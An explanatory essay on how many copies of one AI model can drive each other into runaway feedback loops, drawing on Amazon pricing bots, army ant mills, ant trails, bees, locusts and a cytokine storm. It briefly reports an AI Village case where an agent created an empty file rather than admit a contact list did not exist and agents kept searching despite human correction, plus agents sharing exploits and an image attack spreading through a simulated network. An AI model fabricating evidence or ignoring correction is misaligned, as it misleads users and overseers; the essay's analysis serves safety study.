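# Runaway feedback loops among many copies of the same AI model

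## What is a runaway feedback loop among copies of one AI model?

In a runaway feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause, so a small disturbance grows with each round until something stops it. For example, a microphone howls when it picks up its own loudspeaker, and army ants can follow one another's scent in a circle, sometimes until they die. The same could happen with AI, because companies run many copies of one language model side by side and the copies work on each other's messages, files and results. The question is when such a group can drive itself into a bad state that no single copy would have reached.

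### Agents, copies and contexts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans, acts with the available tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. For instance, a coding agent reads an error message, edits a file, runs the tests and continues from the result.

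A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has them can run as many copies as their hardware can support. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lets a developer spread the huge cost of training over millions of copies. Some products already depend on running multiple copies. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model, and Claude Code, which hands parts of a programming job to subagents.

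Each copy works from its own context, which includes its instructions, the history of its work so far, files, and messages from others. One copy has no access to another's context unless text passes between them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) names only three things that distinguish one agent from another: the context, the model, and the scaffolding (the software and tools around the model). Copies share the same model, so two copies with the same scaffolding differ only in their context.

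Even identical copies with identical contexts can answer differently, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually draws from them at random. Each copy's answer then becomes part of its history, so the copies may drift further apart.

### Gain, and a book for $23 million

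Feedback occurs when part of a system's output returns as its input. It is positive if it strengthens its own cause and negative if it weakens it. A thermostat works by negative feedback. IEEE's *Feedback loop* describes negative feedback in a competitive market, where a high price draws in more supply, which brings the price down.

The number that matters most is the loop gain, the factor by which a small deviation is multiplied on one trip round the loop. Above 1 the deviation grows, and below 1 it fades. So a loop can be positive and still harmless: with a gain of 0.5, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. Damping is anything that lowers the gain. (Negative feedback has its own way of going wrong. A correction that comes too late or too strongly overshoots, and the system starts to swing.)

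A 2011 case on Amazon is a simple example of the arithmetic. Two sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for well over a million dollars each, while used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) tracked the listings daily and worked out each seller's pricing rule. Once a day, the seller "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, "bordeebook", just low enough to undercut it. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order.

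One full round therefore multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

which doubles it about every 2.9 rounds. Eisen's figures fit. When his lab first saw the listings, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook at about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds at 1.268 give $23.7 million, and the peak Eisen recorded, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had finally looked, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still in the old ratio. From that last price the same two rules would have needed only about 51 days to climb back to the peak.

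Neither program was unreasonable on its own. Against a rival with a fixed price of $50, profnath's rule would set a price of $49.92 and bordeebook's would set $63.53, and neither price would then change. Prices spiralled because the product of the two factors, the gain, was above 1. Since profnath undercut by 0.17 per cent, any markup above roughly 0.17 per cent would have made the gain exceed 1. Eisen remarks that neither program had a "sanity check". A price ceiling would have stopped the spiral, because at the ceiling a further rise has no effect and the gain drops to zero.

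The two programs were not copies of each other. Two copies of profnath's rule would have lowered the price by about a third of a per cent per round, while two copies of bordeebook's would have multiplied it by 1.61. Whether a loop among copies runs away therefore depends on how their shared rule responds to its own output.

### The wider concern

Hammond and colleagues, in a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, class runaway feedback loops as a form of destabilising dynamics. They describe a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how certain quantities change over time. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings, plus their strategies if the agents learn. Each learning agent adapts to others that are adapting to it. Such a system can go wrong through feedback loops, endless cycles, chaos (where tiny differences at the start lead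 to entirely different outcomes) or phase transitions (where a small change tips the whole group into a different pattern).

Hammond and colleagues' main real-world case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not start the crash but added to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Hammond and colleagues worry that fast agents leave people little time to react, and that agents with similar strategies may all buy or sell on the same signal. The second problem could get much worse if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

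This was more a forecast than a finding when they wrote it, since by their own account most research on these dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learning programs. It has since become less speculative. In August 2026 William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, counted three prominent incidents within about a year in which groups of agents, not just single agents, had played an important part. Anderson's first lesson is that safety often does not carry over from members to groups, which is also the premise of the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues. Thorough testing of one copy may reveal little about how a hundred will behave together, just as testing profnath's rule against a fixed price would have revealed nothing.

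### How copies affect each other

A loop requires one copy's output to reach another copy and eventually come back. The simplest route is direct messaging, where one copy's reply enters another's context and the second copy answers. Each round takes no longer than writing a reply.

Copies can also affect each other without exchanging messages, through shared traces. A shared trace is anything one agent leaves in a common place that changes what later agents do, such as a file, a count or an entry in a task list. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. One, running on OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another, a Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name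 instead of reporting that there was no list, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The search lasted four days and took more than eight hours of each agent's time, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist.

In the slowest route, a model's output returns as input to a later task or as training data for a later model. Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of the quicker version, in which output returns as input. They had GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. This loss is serious but not clearly a runaway, because losing a steady 6 per cent or so of the remaining facts at each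 rewrite would produce the same fall without any error making the next one more likely.

Feedback through training works differently because it changes the weights, so it affects every copy of the new model at once, including copies that never read the original text. Anderson expects accounts of recent incidents to end up in future training data. He thinks this could reinforce agents' tendency to band together, but he does not expect a large effect.

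### Telling a loop from its look-alikes

One can test for a loop by introducing a small deviation and tracking it. There is a loop if the deviation grows from round to round while the copies can see each other's output, and stops growing when someone cuts that connection. Finding a hundred copies in the same bad state is not by itself evidence of a loop.

Copies of a model often make the same error because they are alike, without influencing one another, which is called a correlated failure. Anthropic expects such failures to be common, with many agents probably making the same bad decision when they face the same situation. Researchers can check for this by measuring an independent baseline, which is what the same agents choose when they cannot see each other. If 30 of 100 copies get a question wrong in isolation and 30 also get it wrong after a discussion, their similarity accounts for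 the whole result. If 80 get it wrong after the discussion, the discussion has contributed to the error. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain how agents come to agree on a falsehood. The agents may already share errors, or they may tend to move towards whatever the others seem to think, a tendency that gets stronger as more of them move.

Collusion is harder to separate from a runaway feedback loop. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, so the natural test is who gains. After adaptive pricing programs spread among German petrol stations from 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense. The Amazon sellers gained nothing, since nobody was going to buy the book. Hammond and colleagues mention the book in their chapter on collusion and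 refer back to it under feedback loops, where it surely fits better. The two can overlap, however, because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high simply by reacting to each other, without messages or any identifiable intention, and that learning is itself a feedback process. Deliberate collusion needs something more, such as agents that communicate about a common plan.

Finally, a single agent can get stuck on its own. Its earlier output stays in its context, so a failed step can lead it to try the same step repeatedly. One can test for this by removing the other agents and checking whether the repetition continues, which would show that the group isn't causing it.

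These tests all involve rerunning the system under changed conditions, which is easy in an experiment but often impossible after an accident. Real cases may also be mixtures. For example, several copies might make the same mistake independently and then each take the others' agreement as confirmation.

### Why sameness could matter twice

One reason to single out copies of one model is that their first errors tend to coincide. If 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake, the expected number of mistakes is one, whether or not the agents are alike. Suppose the group tips into a runaway loop only when at least ten agents err together. The chance of that is less than one in ten million if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred if the agents are perfect duplicates that all err or all succeed. Real copies fall somewhere between because their contexts and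 random draws differ, but even a modest correlation makes a large joint error far more likely than it would be with independent errors.

Sameness may also raise the gain once an error is circulating, because each copy's output may be more persuasive or more usable to the next. Reid and colleagues argue that agents built on one model share blind spots and are therefore worse at catching each other's errors. This seems plausible, because an argument that one copy found convincing enough to write down has already passed the only check the next copy can apply. A trick that works for one copy will also tend to work for another with the same skills and tools. In one incident that Anderson discusses, agents used exploits that other agents had shared. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment on a deliberate attack, in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated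 network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes about twenty steps.

A runaway feedback loop doesn't require identical weights. The agents that searched for the nonexistent contact list came from more than one company, and Reid and colleagues conclude that a mixed group can weaken such a cascade but may not prevent it.

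## Why do army ants sometimes circle until they die?

Army ant workers come close to a natural example of many copies following one rule. They are almost blind, and each follows the scent that earlier ants left on the ground while adding its own. This rule usually keeps the colony fed. Occasionally, though, the trail closes into a loop, and the ants walk around it until they are exhausted or dead. Biologists call this an ant mill.

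### A circle 1,200 feet round

In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a very large mill at a research station in British Guiana. A colony had nested beside an outhouse, and Beebe's party had killed about three-quarters of it with chemicals. That night the survivors wandered in no common direction. At six the next morning Beebe found a broad column of them, six abreast in places. They seemed to be moving to a new nest, since most were carrying eggs or larvae. Beebe followed the column from the outhouse to the river beach, then through undergrowth and a hollow log and back to the outhouse. The two ends of the column met there, on a fallen tree a few feet from the old nest.

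The circuit measured 1,200 feet (about 366 metres), and Beebe put one lap at about two and a half hours. (He timed the ants walking at 2 to 2.75 inches a second, which would give a lap of only one and a half to two hours, so either the ants paused or his lap time is rough.) Beetles and flies that live among army ants circled with them. At noon an hour of heavy rain almost wiped out the column, but it formed again when the sun returned. At midnight the ants were still walking. By the second morning many had dropped their loads, and the pace had slowed.

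Eventually only a thin single line of ants was left. One exhausted ant then strayed off along the beach, several others followed its scent, and the rest of the line followed them into the jungle. Beebe never learned whether they survived. The ants left the circle by following scent, just as they had when they were stuck in it, presumably because so few ants were still using the old trail that the scent of a single stray could compete with it.

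Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, analysed a mill that formed in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, and compared it with an earlier laboratory case and with circling in caterpillars and schools of fish. Most of the ants in the Panama mill had died by the end of the next day, according to The Daily Ant's *The Spiral of Death* (2024).

### How the circle closes and keeps going

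A mill usually starts when something disrupts the scent and cuts a group of foragers off from the main column, as the biologist Frédéric Delsuc explained in a 2003 essay drawing on Schneirla. In the field, the cause can be an exceptionally severe rainstorm, according to Couzin and Franks (2002) in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*. They add that mills form when a moderate number of ants are confined to a small area, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory. Beebe's chemicals may have had the same effect as a storm, although his ants had plenty of room.

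The cut-off ants still follow scent, but the only fresh scent nearby is their own. If one of them crosses its earlier path or comes up behind the last ant in the group, the trail becomes a loop. Others join because army ants recruit very strongly. In *Mass recruitment by army ants* (1975), Chadab and Rettenmeyer found that a single ant can draw scores of workers to prey with a chemical trail and brief contacts, and that those workers then recruit more. On an ordinary raid this brings many ants to food, but on a closed path it only adds ants to the loop, and each lap renews the scent that keeps them there.

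An ant in the circle cannot notice the mistake. Couzin and Franks estimated from film that army ants react to one another only within about 1.2 centimetres. Over that distance, a piece of Beebe's 366-metre circuit is indistinguishable from a piece of a good trail, because it smells strongly and other ants are using it. On an ordinary trail, the ants at the front either reach prey or fail to, and what they find changes the traffic behind them. A closed trail has no front, so the ants on it get no information from outside the loop.

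Scent explains why the ants stay on the path, but not why they all circle in the same direction. To explain that, Couzin and Franks built a computer simulation of 50 ants. They put the ants at random positions on a short stretch of trail, some facing one way and some the other, and joined the trail's ends so that an ant leaving at one end came back in at the other. The scent was fixed and didn't indicate direction. When two ants came too close, each turned away from the other.

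By chance, slightly more ants would be going one way than the other. Those in the minority met more oncoming traffic, and repeated head-on encounters turned some of them round. This enlarged the majority, so the remaining ants met even more oncoming traffic, until nearly all the ants were moving in the same direction. This happened only when the ants avoided each other at a moderate rate. If they turned too slowly they jammed, and if they turned too sharply their directions never lined up. So a mill seems to contain two positive feedback loops, one through scent and one through collisions, and the second turns round the ants that might have broken the first.

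### Why evolution has left the flaw in place

Mills kill army ants, yet over a very long time the ants haven't evolved a way to avoid them. Delsuc's explanation is that their evolutionary history constrains them. Army ants always hunt in groups and regularly move their nests, which are among the traits that biologists call the army ant syndrome. Delsuc relied on evidence that this set of traits evolved once, long ago, and that no descendant has lost it. A species that can feed only in groups needs workers that stay with the group, and those workers will sometimes follow it in a circle.

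*Independent evolution of a living bridge in the old world army ant* (2026) reports that the syndrome evolved separately in the New World and the Old World, so the single origin now looks wrong. This only slightly weakens Delsuc's argument, since a lineage can be unable to leave a way of life whether its ancestors adopted it once or twice. If anything, two origins suggest that the benefits of this way of life outweigh the harm from an occasional disaster.

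A mill's losses are small compared with the size of a colony and what its raids bring in. Couzin and Franks report that a colony of *Eciton burchellii*, the best-studied army ant, has half a million or more workers, and that a single raid can involve up to 200,000 foragers and collect up to 30,000 prey items. If a mill kills 500 workers, such a colony loses about 0.1 per cent of its workforce. Science Frontiers' *Army ants* (1989), reporting on the ideas of the biologist Nigel Franks, contrasts a hundred army ants, which will circle on a flat surface until they die of exhaustion, with a whole colony, which can raid a forest and hold its nest temperature steady to within a degree.

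Couzin and Franks found that army ants make very few errors in following a trail. They think this is an adaptation, because the ants depend almost entirely on scent to stay with the swarm. They suggest that less accurate following may help species that don't hunt in swarms, because an ant that loses the trail may find new food. An army ant that followed trails less accurately would presumably escape from circles sooner, but it would also get lost on ordinary raids, which are far more common than circles.

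### How a trail locks in

Ants following one another can also create a feedback loop that keeps them on a poor route that does lead somewhere. This case is better understood than circling because experimenters can repeat it. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave colonies of Argentine ants a bridge that split into two equal branches and rejoined. At first the ants used both branches about equally. After a while nearly all of them used the same branch, but which one varied from trial to trial.

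Deneubourg's group described this with a choice rule. Let A and B be the numbers of ants that have already crossed by each branch, standing in for the scent they left. The probability that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n).

The constant k sets how much scent the ants need before they respond clearly. When A and B are both much smaller than k, the odds are close to 50:50. The exponent n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference between the branches. With n = 1 and a lot of scent, an ant's chance of picking a branch is roughly proportional to the scent on it. With a larger n, the ant favours the stronger branch more than proportionally. The usual values for these experiments are n of about 2 and k of about 20. However, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*,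 note that a different set-up, with ants in a corridor, gave an exponent of 4.

Suppose 30 ants have taken branch A and 20 have taken B. The next ant takes A with probability

50² / (50² + 40²) = 2,500 / 4,100 ≈ 0.61.

After 100 crossings against 50, the probability is 120² / (120² + 70²), or about 0.75. In both cases the probability is higher than A's share of the earlier crossings (0.60 in the first case and 0.67 in the second). So A's share tends to rise, which raises the probability again.

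Early on, the same rule works in the opposite direction. After 6 crossings against 4, A's share is also 0.60, but the next ant takes A with a probability of only 0.54, and the lead tends to shrink. One can find the turning point by comparing the next ant's bias towards A with the bias in the crossings so far. For a small lead, the first is larger than the second by a factor of

nT / (T + 2k),

where T is the total number of crossings. This factor is the loop gain. With n = 2 and k = 20 it is 0.4 after 10 crossings, exactly 1 after 40, and close to 2 after several hundred. The colony therefore begins by correcting chance differences, and after about 40 crossings it begins to amplify them. Nothing about the individual ants has changed in the meantime. There is simply more scent on the ground. If n were 1, the gain would stay below 1 however many ants crossed, and the trail would never lock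 in.

That last point made biologists think that each ant must respond disproportionately to scent. Perna and colleagues tested this by filming Argentine ants in an empty arena and estimating, from where earlier ants had walked, how much scent lay to each ant's left and right. Across 600,000 tracked movements, the angle of turn depended on the difference between the two amounts divided by their sum. This is a proportional response, equivalent to n = 1. Even so, when the researchers simulated ants following this rule on a bridge with two branches, about 70 per cent of them ended up on one branch.

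The ants' wobbly walk explains this. An ant approaching a fork makes many small turns, each with a slight bias towards the stronger scent and a large random error. Over the approach, the errors partly cancel out while the bias adds up, so a small difference in scent can produce a large difference in where the ants arrive. Perna and colleagues showed mathematically that this produces an S-shaped response much like the one in Deneubourg's rule. Their figure of 70 per cent is well below what real colonies reach on bridges, but they did not expect the numbers to match because they had left out the ants' habit of following walls. Their result still shows that a colony can lock in even when each ant responds only moderately.

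Lock-in does the most harm when conditions change. If a short and a long branch are both open from the start, the ants on the short one get back sooner, so its scent builds up first and the colony usually settles on it. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) also added the short branch late, when the colony already had a trail on the long one. Most of the ants kept to the long branch. The choice rule helps explain why. After 100 crossings by the long branch and none by the new one, an ant takes the new one with a probability of 2.7 per cent. After 500 crossings, the probability is about 0.15 per cent. Those few ants leave scent on the short branch, but the others keep adding scent to the long one.

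### The brakes that usually work

Most ant trails neither close into circles nor stay stuck on bad routes for long, because several things weaken them. The simplest is evaporation, which soon erases a trail that loses its traffic. In the choice rule, evaporation limits T, which now stands for the scent still on the ground. At a steady flow, T is the number of ants per minute multiplied by the average lifetime of the scent in minutes. If that lifetime is 30 minutes, a time scale that Perna and colleagues assumed in one of their checks, one ant a minute keeps T at 30 and the gain at 0.86, so chance differences fade. Ten ants a minute keep T at 300 and the gain at 1.76, so the trail locks in.

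Evaporation therefore limits the feedback well on quiet trails but poorly on busy ones. It also weakens both branches in the same proportion, so it doesn't favour the better one. Even with evaporation, only about one ant in 260 would try the new branch in the late-branch case, with ten ants a minute on the long branch. Beebe's circle fits this pattern. While the ants marched six abreast, they renewed the scent far faster than it could fade, and the circle broke only after exhaustion had reduced the traffic.

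Ants that turn back are a second check on the feedback. Colonies of *Lasius niger*, the common black garden ant, reliably choose the shorter of two paths, and Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared mathematical models with experiments to find out which of three mechanisms was responsible. Laying scent on both the outward and homeward trips contributed much less than U-turns did. The share of ants that turned back depended on the path, so the U-turns carried information about the route that did not come from the scent.

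If a fraction u of the ants on each of two equal branches turn round and take the other one, the loop gain falls by a factor of 1 − 2u. With one ant in four turning back, a gain of 1.76 drops to 0.88, and the trail no longer locks in. U-turns help more if they happen mainly on the worse branch. Suppose again that ten ants a minute are locked on to the long branch, and that a fixed share of those who enter it turn back and take the short one, leaving scent only on the branch they cross completely. Under the choice rule with the 30-minute scent, the long branch keeps about 85 per cent of the traffic if one ant in ten turns back, but if one in five does, the short branch steadily gains traffic until it has more than 99 per cent. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that a modest minority of ants acting on their own evidence can free a colony that evaporation would leave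 stuck.

U-turns don't help in a mill, because an ant that turns round has no better branch to take and runs into the oncoming column, where collisions soon turn it back. Couzin and Franks report that nobody has seen stable two-way traffic in a mill. On a raid trail, ants that experimenters turn round quickly go back to their original direction without colliding with other ants. This suggests that ants have some sense of direction of their own on a raid, but it evidently isn't enough on a closed circuit.

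Some ant species mark routes without food. Elva Robinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that Pharaoh's ants, a small species common in heated buildings, leave a repellent scent at a fork in the trail, on the branch that leads to no food. Ants that reach this "no entry" mark tend to turn away. Like a U-turn, this lowers the loop gain, because the attractive scent on the bad branch draws fewer ants to renew it. Unlike a U-turn, it also lets later ants avoid the branch without having to discover the problem themselves. The repellent affects only the bad branch, while evaporation weakens the scent on both. But the repellent is also a shared trace, so it could mislead ants too. If food appeared on a branch marked as empty, few ants would find it until the mark faded.

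Honeybees can interrupt each other directly. When a swarm needs a new home, scout bees dance to advertise the sites they have found. The dances recruit more scouts, some of which then dance for the same site, creating positive feedback like that of a scent trail. Thomas Seeley and colleagues showed in 2012 that scouts also give a stop signal. A scout butts its head against a dancer and makes a short beep, after which the dancer is more likely to stop. Scouts mostly signal bees dancing for a site other than their own. If each dancer for a site would otherwise recruit 1.5 new dancers, but stop signals halve the length of its dance, it recruits only 0.75, and support for that site shrinks.

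Stop signals slow the growth of support for each site, but they also amplify any difference in support between the two. Supporters of the more popular site send more stop signals, so the rival site loses dancers and its supporters send fewer signals back. Seeley and colleagues regard this amplification as the main benefit, because a swarm with two equally good sites could otherwise stay divided. Their mathematical model showed that enough mutual stopping breaks the deadlock.

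## What happens when every member of a group reacts alike?

If all the members of a group start reacting at the same level of a signal, their combined response can be much larger than the situation requires. The group may then overshoot and have to correct itself again, or each reaction may trigger more of the same. Honeybees can overshoot when they cool a nest. Desert locusts trigger other locusts as they form a swarm, and immune cells trigger other immune cells by releasing alarm signals. These cases differ in how much of the harm comes from the members' similarity and how much from their strong influence on each other.

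### Bees with one father

Honeybee larvae and pupae need steady warmth, and *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat* (Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues, 2021) gives the range as 32 to 36 °C. Workers cool the nest by fanning hot air out and evaporating water, and warm it by huddling together and making heat with their flight muscles. No bee directs them. Each worker has a threshold, the temperature at which it joins in. A queen normally mates with 20 to 30 males, so a colony contains many groups of half-sisters, whose thresholds may differ because they have different fathers.

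Julia Jones and colleagues tested whether this mixture steadies the nest in *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004). An account for Dutch beekeepers, *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* by Jones and Vennaas (2005), gives the details. In four colonies, the queen had received sperm from only one male, so all the workers had the same father. In four others, the queen had mated naturally. The researchers gave both groups equal numbers of workers and amounts of brood, then measured the temperature in the middle of the brood nest for four weeks. Both groups averaged 35 °C, but the single-father colonies ranged from 33.8 to 36.2 °C and the mixed ones only from 34.6 to 35.4 °C, a range one-third as wide. When the researchers heated the room to 40 °C for an hour, the temperature swings were almost four times as large in the single-father colonies as in the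 mixed ones.

Jones's team looked for the cause in a third experiment. They took two colonies with five fathers each, warmed the room from 25 to 40 °C, and used DNA to identify the fathers of the bees fanning at the entrance. In one colony, the daughters of two fathers hardly fanned, while the daughters of two others fanned a great deal. Fanning was more even across fathers in the second colony. This suggests that thresholds vary with the father, although the bees that stayed away from the entrance may have been cooling the nest another way, such as by evaporating water inside.

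### A hundred bees, one threshold

A small model shows how a shared threshold can produce such swings. Suppose 100 bees check the temperature once a minute. The surroundings warm the nest by 0.5 °C a minute and each fanning bee cools it by 0.02 °C a minute, so 25 fanning bees would keep its temperature steady. The nest starts at 36 °C. In one version, every bee fans whenever the temperature is above 35 °C. In the other, the bees' thresholds are spread evenly from 34 to 38 °C, so 25 more bees fan for each extra degree within that range.

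| Minute | One threshold: temperature | Bees fanning | Spread thresholds: temperature | Bees fanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 °C | 100 | 36.0 °C | 50 |
| 1 | 34.5 °C | 0 | 35.5 °C | 38 |
| 2 | 35.0 °C | 0 | 35.3 °C | 31 |
| 3 | 35.5 °C | 100 | 35.1 °C | 28 |
| 4 | 34.0 °C | 0 | 35.1 °C | 27 |
| 5 | 34.5 °C | 0 | 35.0 °C | 26 |

If all 100 bees respond at the same temperature, the nest keeps cycling between 34 and 35.5 °C indefinitely, because holding it steady takes 25 bees and the colony can only supply none or 100. If the bees respond at different temperatures, the nest's distance from 35 °C halves every minute until it settles there.

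The spread doesn't have to be wide. If the thresholds span w degrees, each extra degree of warmth brings in 100/w bees, which cool the nest by 2/w °C a minute. So each minute multiplies a small deviation by

1 − 2/w.

This is the loop gain, and a negative value means that the nest overshoots to the other side. At w = 4 the gain is 0.5, as in the table. At w = 2 it is zero, and the bees correct the error in one minute. At w = 1 it is −1, so the nest overshoots by as much as it was off before. When w is below 1, the swings grow until all the bees are fanning or none are.

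The swings depend on delay as much as on the shared threshold. If identical bees checked the temperature every second, they would stop fanning before they had cooled the nest too far, and the swings would shrink from 1.5 °C to about 0.025 °C. Spreading the thresholds also has a drawback. If the surroundings warmed the nest twice as fast, the colony would need 50 fanning bees, which it would have only at 36 °C, so the nest would settle a degree warmer.

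In this case, the harm comes from the bees being alike. They all share the same temperature threshold, and their response changes the nest's temperature, which they then react to again. They don't have to influence each other directly, the way ants do with scent.

Later work suggests that fanning matters less than it does in this model. *Limits and mechanisms of honey bee colonial thermoregulation in the heat* (2026) reports that in heated colonies the honey, wax and bees' bodies absorbed heat at about 20 watts, while extra evaporation removed only 0.6 watts. Stored heat slows temperature changes, which gives the bees more time to respond. Heat storage would explain the difference between Jones's two groups only if the single-father colonies happened to hold less honey. That is possible with four colonies in each group, but it wouldn't explain why some fathers' daughters fanned more than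 others.

Bees may also start fanning at different temperatures for reasons other than having different fathers. *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* (2025) tested two colonies and found that the bees that tolerated heat worst started fanning first. A spread of thresholds damps swings in hive temperature equally well whether or not it comes from differences in fathers.

### Locusts that crowd because they are crowded

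The bees' reactions counteract temperature changes, so at worst a shared threshold makes the temperature swing. Desert locusts instead react to crowding by crowding together more.

Desert locusts normally live alone and avoid each other, at a density of about three per 100 square metres (National Geographic, *The swarm-maker molecule*). When drought shrinks the pasture, they have to gather on what is left (Scientific American, *When Grasshoppers Go Biblical*). In *Serotonin Mediates Behavioral Gregarization Underlying Swarm Formation in Desert Locusts*, Anstey, Rogers and colleagues (2009) showed that solitary locusts behaved like members of a swarm after two hours of forced crowding. They became more active and were attracted to other locusts. Either the jostling of their hind legs by other locusts or the combined sight and smell of other locusts was enough to trigger the change.

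Anstey and colleagues traced the change to serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. They scored each locust's behaviour from 0 (solitary) to 1 (fully gregarious, or swarm-like). The most gregarious locusts had about three times as much serotonin in the nerve centres of the thorax as the most solitary ones. To test whether serotonin was the cause, the researchers blocked its action in some solitary locusts and then stroked their hind legs for an hour. Their median score was 0.27, against 0.91 for locusts given only salt water. The researchers also put serotonin directly on the nerve centres of locusts kept alone, and the median score rose to 0.6, against 0.07 without it.

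The chemistry may be particular to this species, since *Serotonin enhances solitariness in phase transition of the migratory locust* reports the opposite effect in another. But the loop doesn't depend on the chemical. It requires only that crowding makes locusts seek company, since each locust that does adds to the crowding.

Locusts normally avoid each other, which stops the loop. At low density, a chance cluster breaks up because its members move apart, which is negative feedback. After a few hours of crowding, they gather instead, and the feedback becomes positive. This change takes days to reverse, and according to Scientific American it rarely reverses in the wild, because locusts that breed while swarming have offspring that are swarmers from birth. Few things then stop a swarm except running out of food or reaching an ocean.

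### Does a band need a minimum density?

Young locusts form marching bands only when they move in the same direction. In 2006, Jerome Buhl and colleagues put different numbers of them in a ring-shaped arena to study how this happens. Up to about 17 locusts per square metre, they seldom moved in a common direction. From about 25 to 62, they marched together for long periods but sometimes all reversed. Above about 74, they kept to one direction. The experiment became a standard example of a group switching to ordered movement at a critical density.

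The critical density now looks doubtful. In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025), Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues let real locusts walk among virtual ones projected around them. The researchers could then vary the crowd's density, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, separately from how well its members agreed on a direction, although the two normally rise together. The real locusts followed an orderly band even when it was sparse, and density made no significant difference. Sayin and colleagues also reanalysed Buhl's data, allowing for the statistical effects of group size, and again found no effect of density.

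The feedback remains, because a locust that joins an orderly band makes it more orderly. If density doesn't matter, keeping a group sparse may not prevent its members from moving in the same direction. But solitary locusts did not follow the virtual band at all, so the earlier change in behaviour, which does depend on crowding, determines whether a band forms.

Sayin and colleagues also questioned the idea that locusts copy their neighbours' direction. When they placed a locust between two parallel bands, it mostly headed for one of them rather than marching alongside both. The locusts seem to chase the individuals in front, and this is enough to produce a band.

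### When a spread of thresholds makes things worse

Most of the harm comes from the locusts' strong influence on one another, though they also have to react to crowding in the same way. In a self-reinforcing loop like this, a more varied population can be less safe, even though variety makes bees safer.

If each of 100 locusts joins a crowd only after 50 others have joined, a chance cluster of ten attracts nobody. But if one locust starts a crowd and the other 99 have different thresholds, needing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 others to join first, the first locust brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in 1978. The most sensitive members set off the less sensitive ones, so a group with identical, high thresholds can be safer than a varied group with the same average. Mixing different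 AI models could therefore reduce an overshoot but still fail to stop a cascade.

### Six volunteers in London

Human T cells (white blood cells that help direct the immune response to infection) communicate through small proteins called cytokines. Some cytokines activate more immune cells, which release more cytokines, while others calm the response. In a cytokine storm, the body releases so many cytokines that they damage its organs.

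On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412. This antibody was meant to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by stimulating regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. Six men received the drug and two received salt water. The doctors who later treated them described what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006).

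All six who received the drug became ill within 90 minutes. The median level of TNF-α, a cytokine that promotes inflammation, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 after one hour and 4,676 after four. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They received steroids, dialysis and an antibody that blocks one cytokine signal. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

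Suntharalingam and colleagues were struck by how alike the six men's reactions were. The reactions were a correlated failure, because nothing passed from one man to another and any feedback loop ran within each man's own body.

### The restraints that failed

*Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* (Yiu, Graham and Stengel, 2012) explains that a T cell normally needs two signals to become active. One comes through the cell's own receptor, which recognises a particular target, and the other through a surface molecule called CD28. The receptors differ from cell to cell, so an infection normally activates only the few T cells that recognise it. The drug TGN1412 bypassed this restraint because it could activate T cells through CD28 without the usual signal from a target. CD28 is the same on all the cells that carry it, so the variety of their receptors gave no protection.

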